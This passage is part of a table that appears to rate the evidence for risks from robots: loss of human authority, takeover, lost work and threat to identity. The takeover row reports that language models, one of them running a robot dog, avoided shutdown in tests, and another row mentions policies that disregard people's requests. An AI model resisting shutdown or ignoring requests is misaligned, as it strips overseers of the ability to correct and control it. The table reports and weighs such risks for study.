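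| Loss of human authority | Policies that disregard requests, people who trust robots too much, and services that can't run without robots | Moderate. Experiments show the first two, but dependence on a large scale is still a prediction |
| Takeover | Resistance to correction, by robots that are capable and numerous enough for it to matter | Weak. Language models, including one that ran a robot dog, have avoided shutdown in tests, but no known robot has come close to a takeover |
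| Lost work | None of the four kinds of going against the plan. The robot does its job and costs less than a person | Strong for particular jobs, disputed for employment as a whole |
| Threat to identity | Again no divergence, only robots that look human or outperform people | Moderate evidence that people feel it, mostly from short experiments with videos and pictures |
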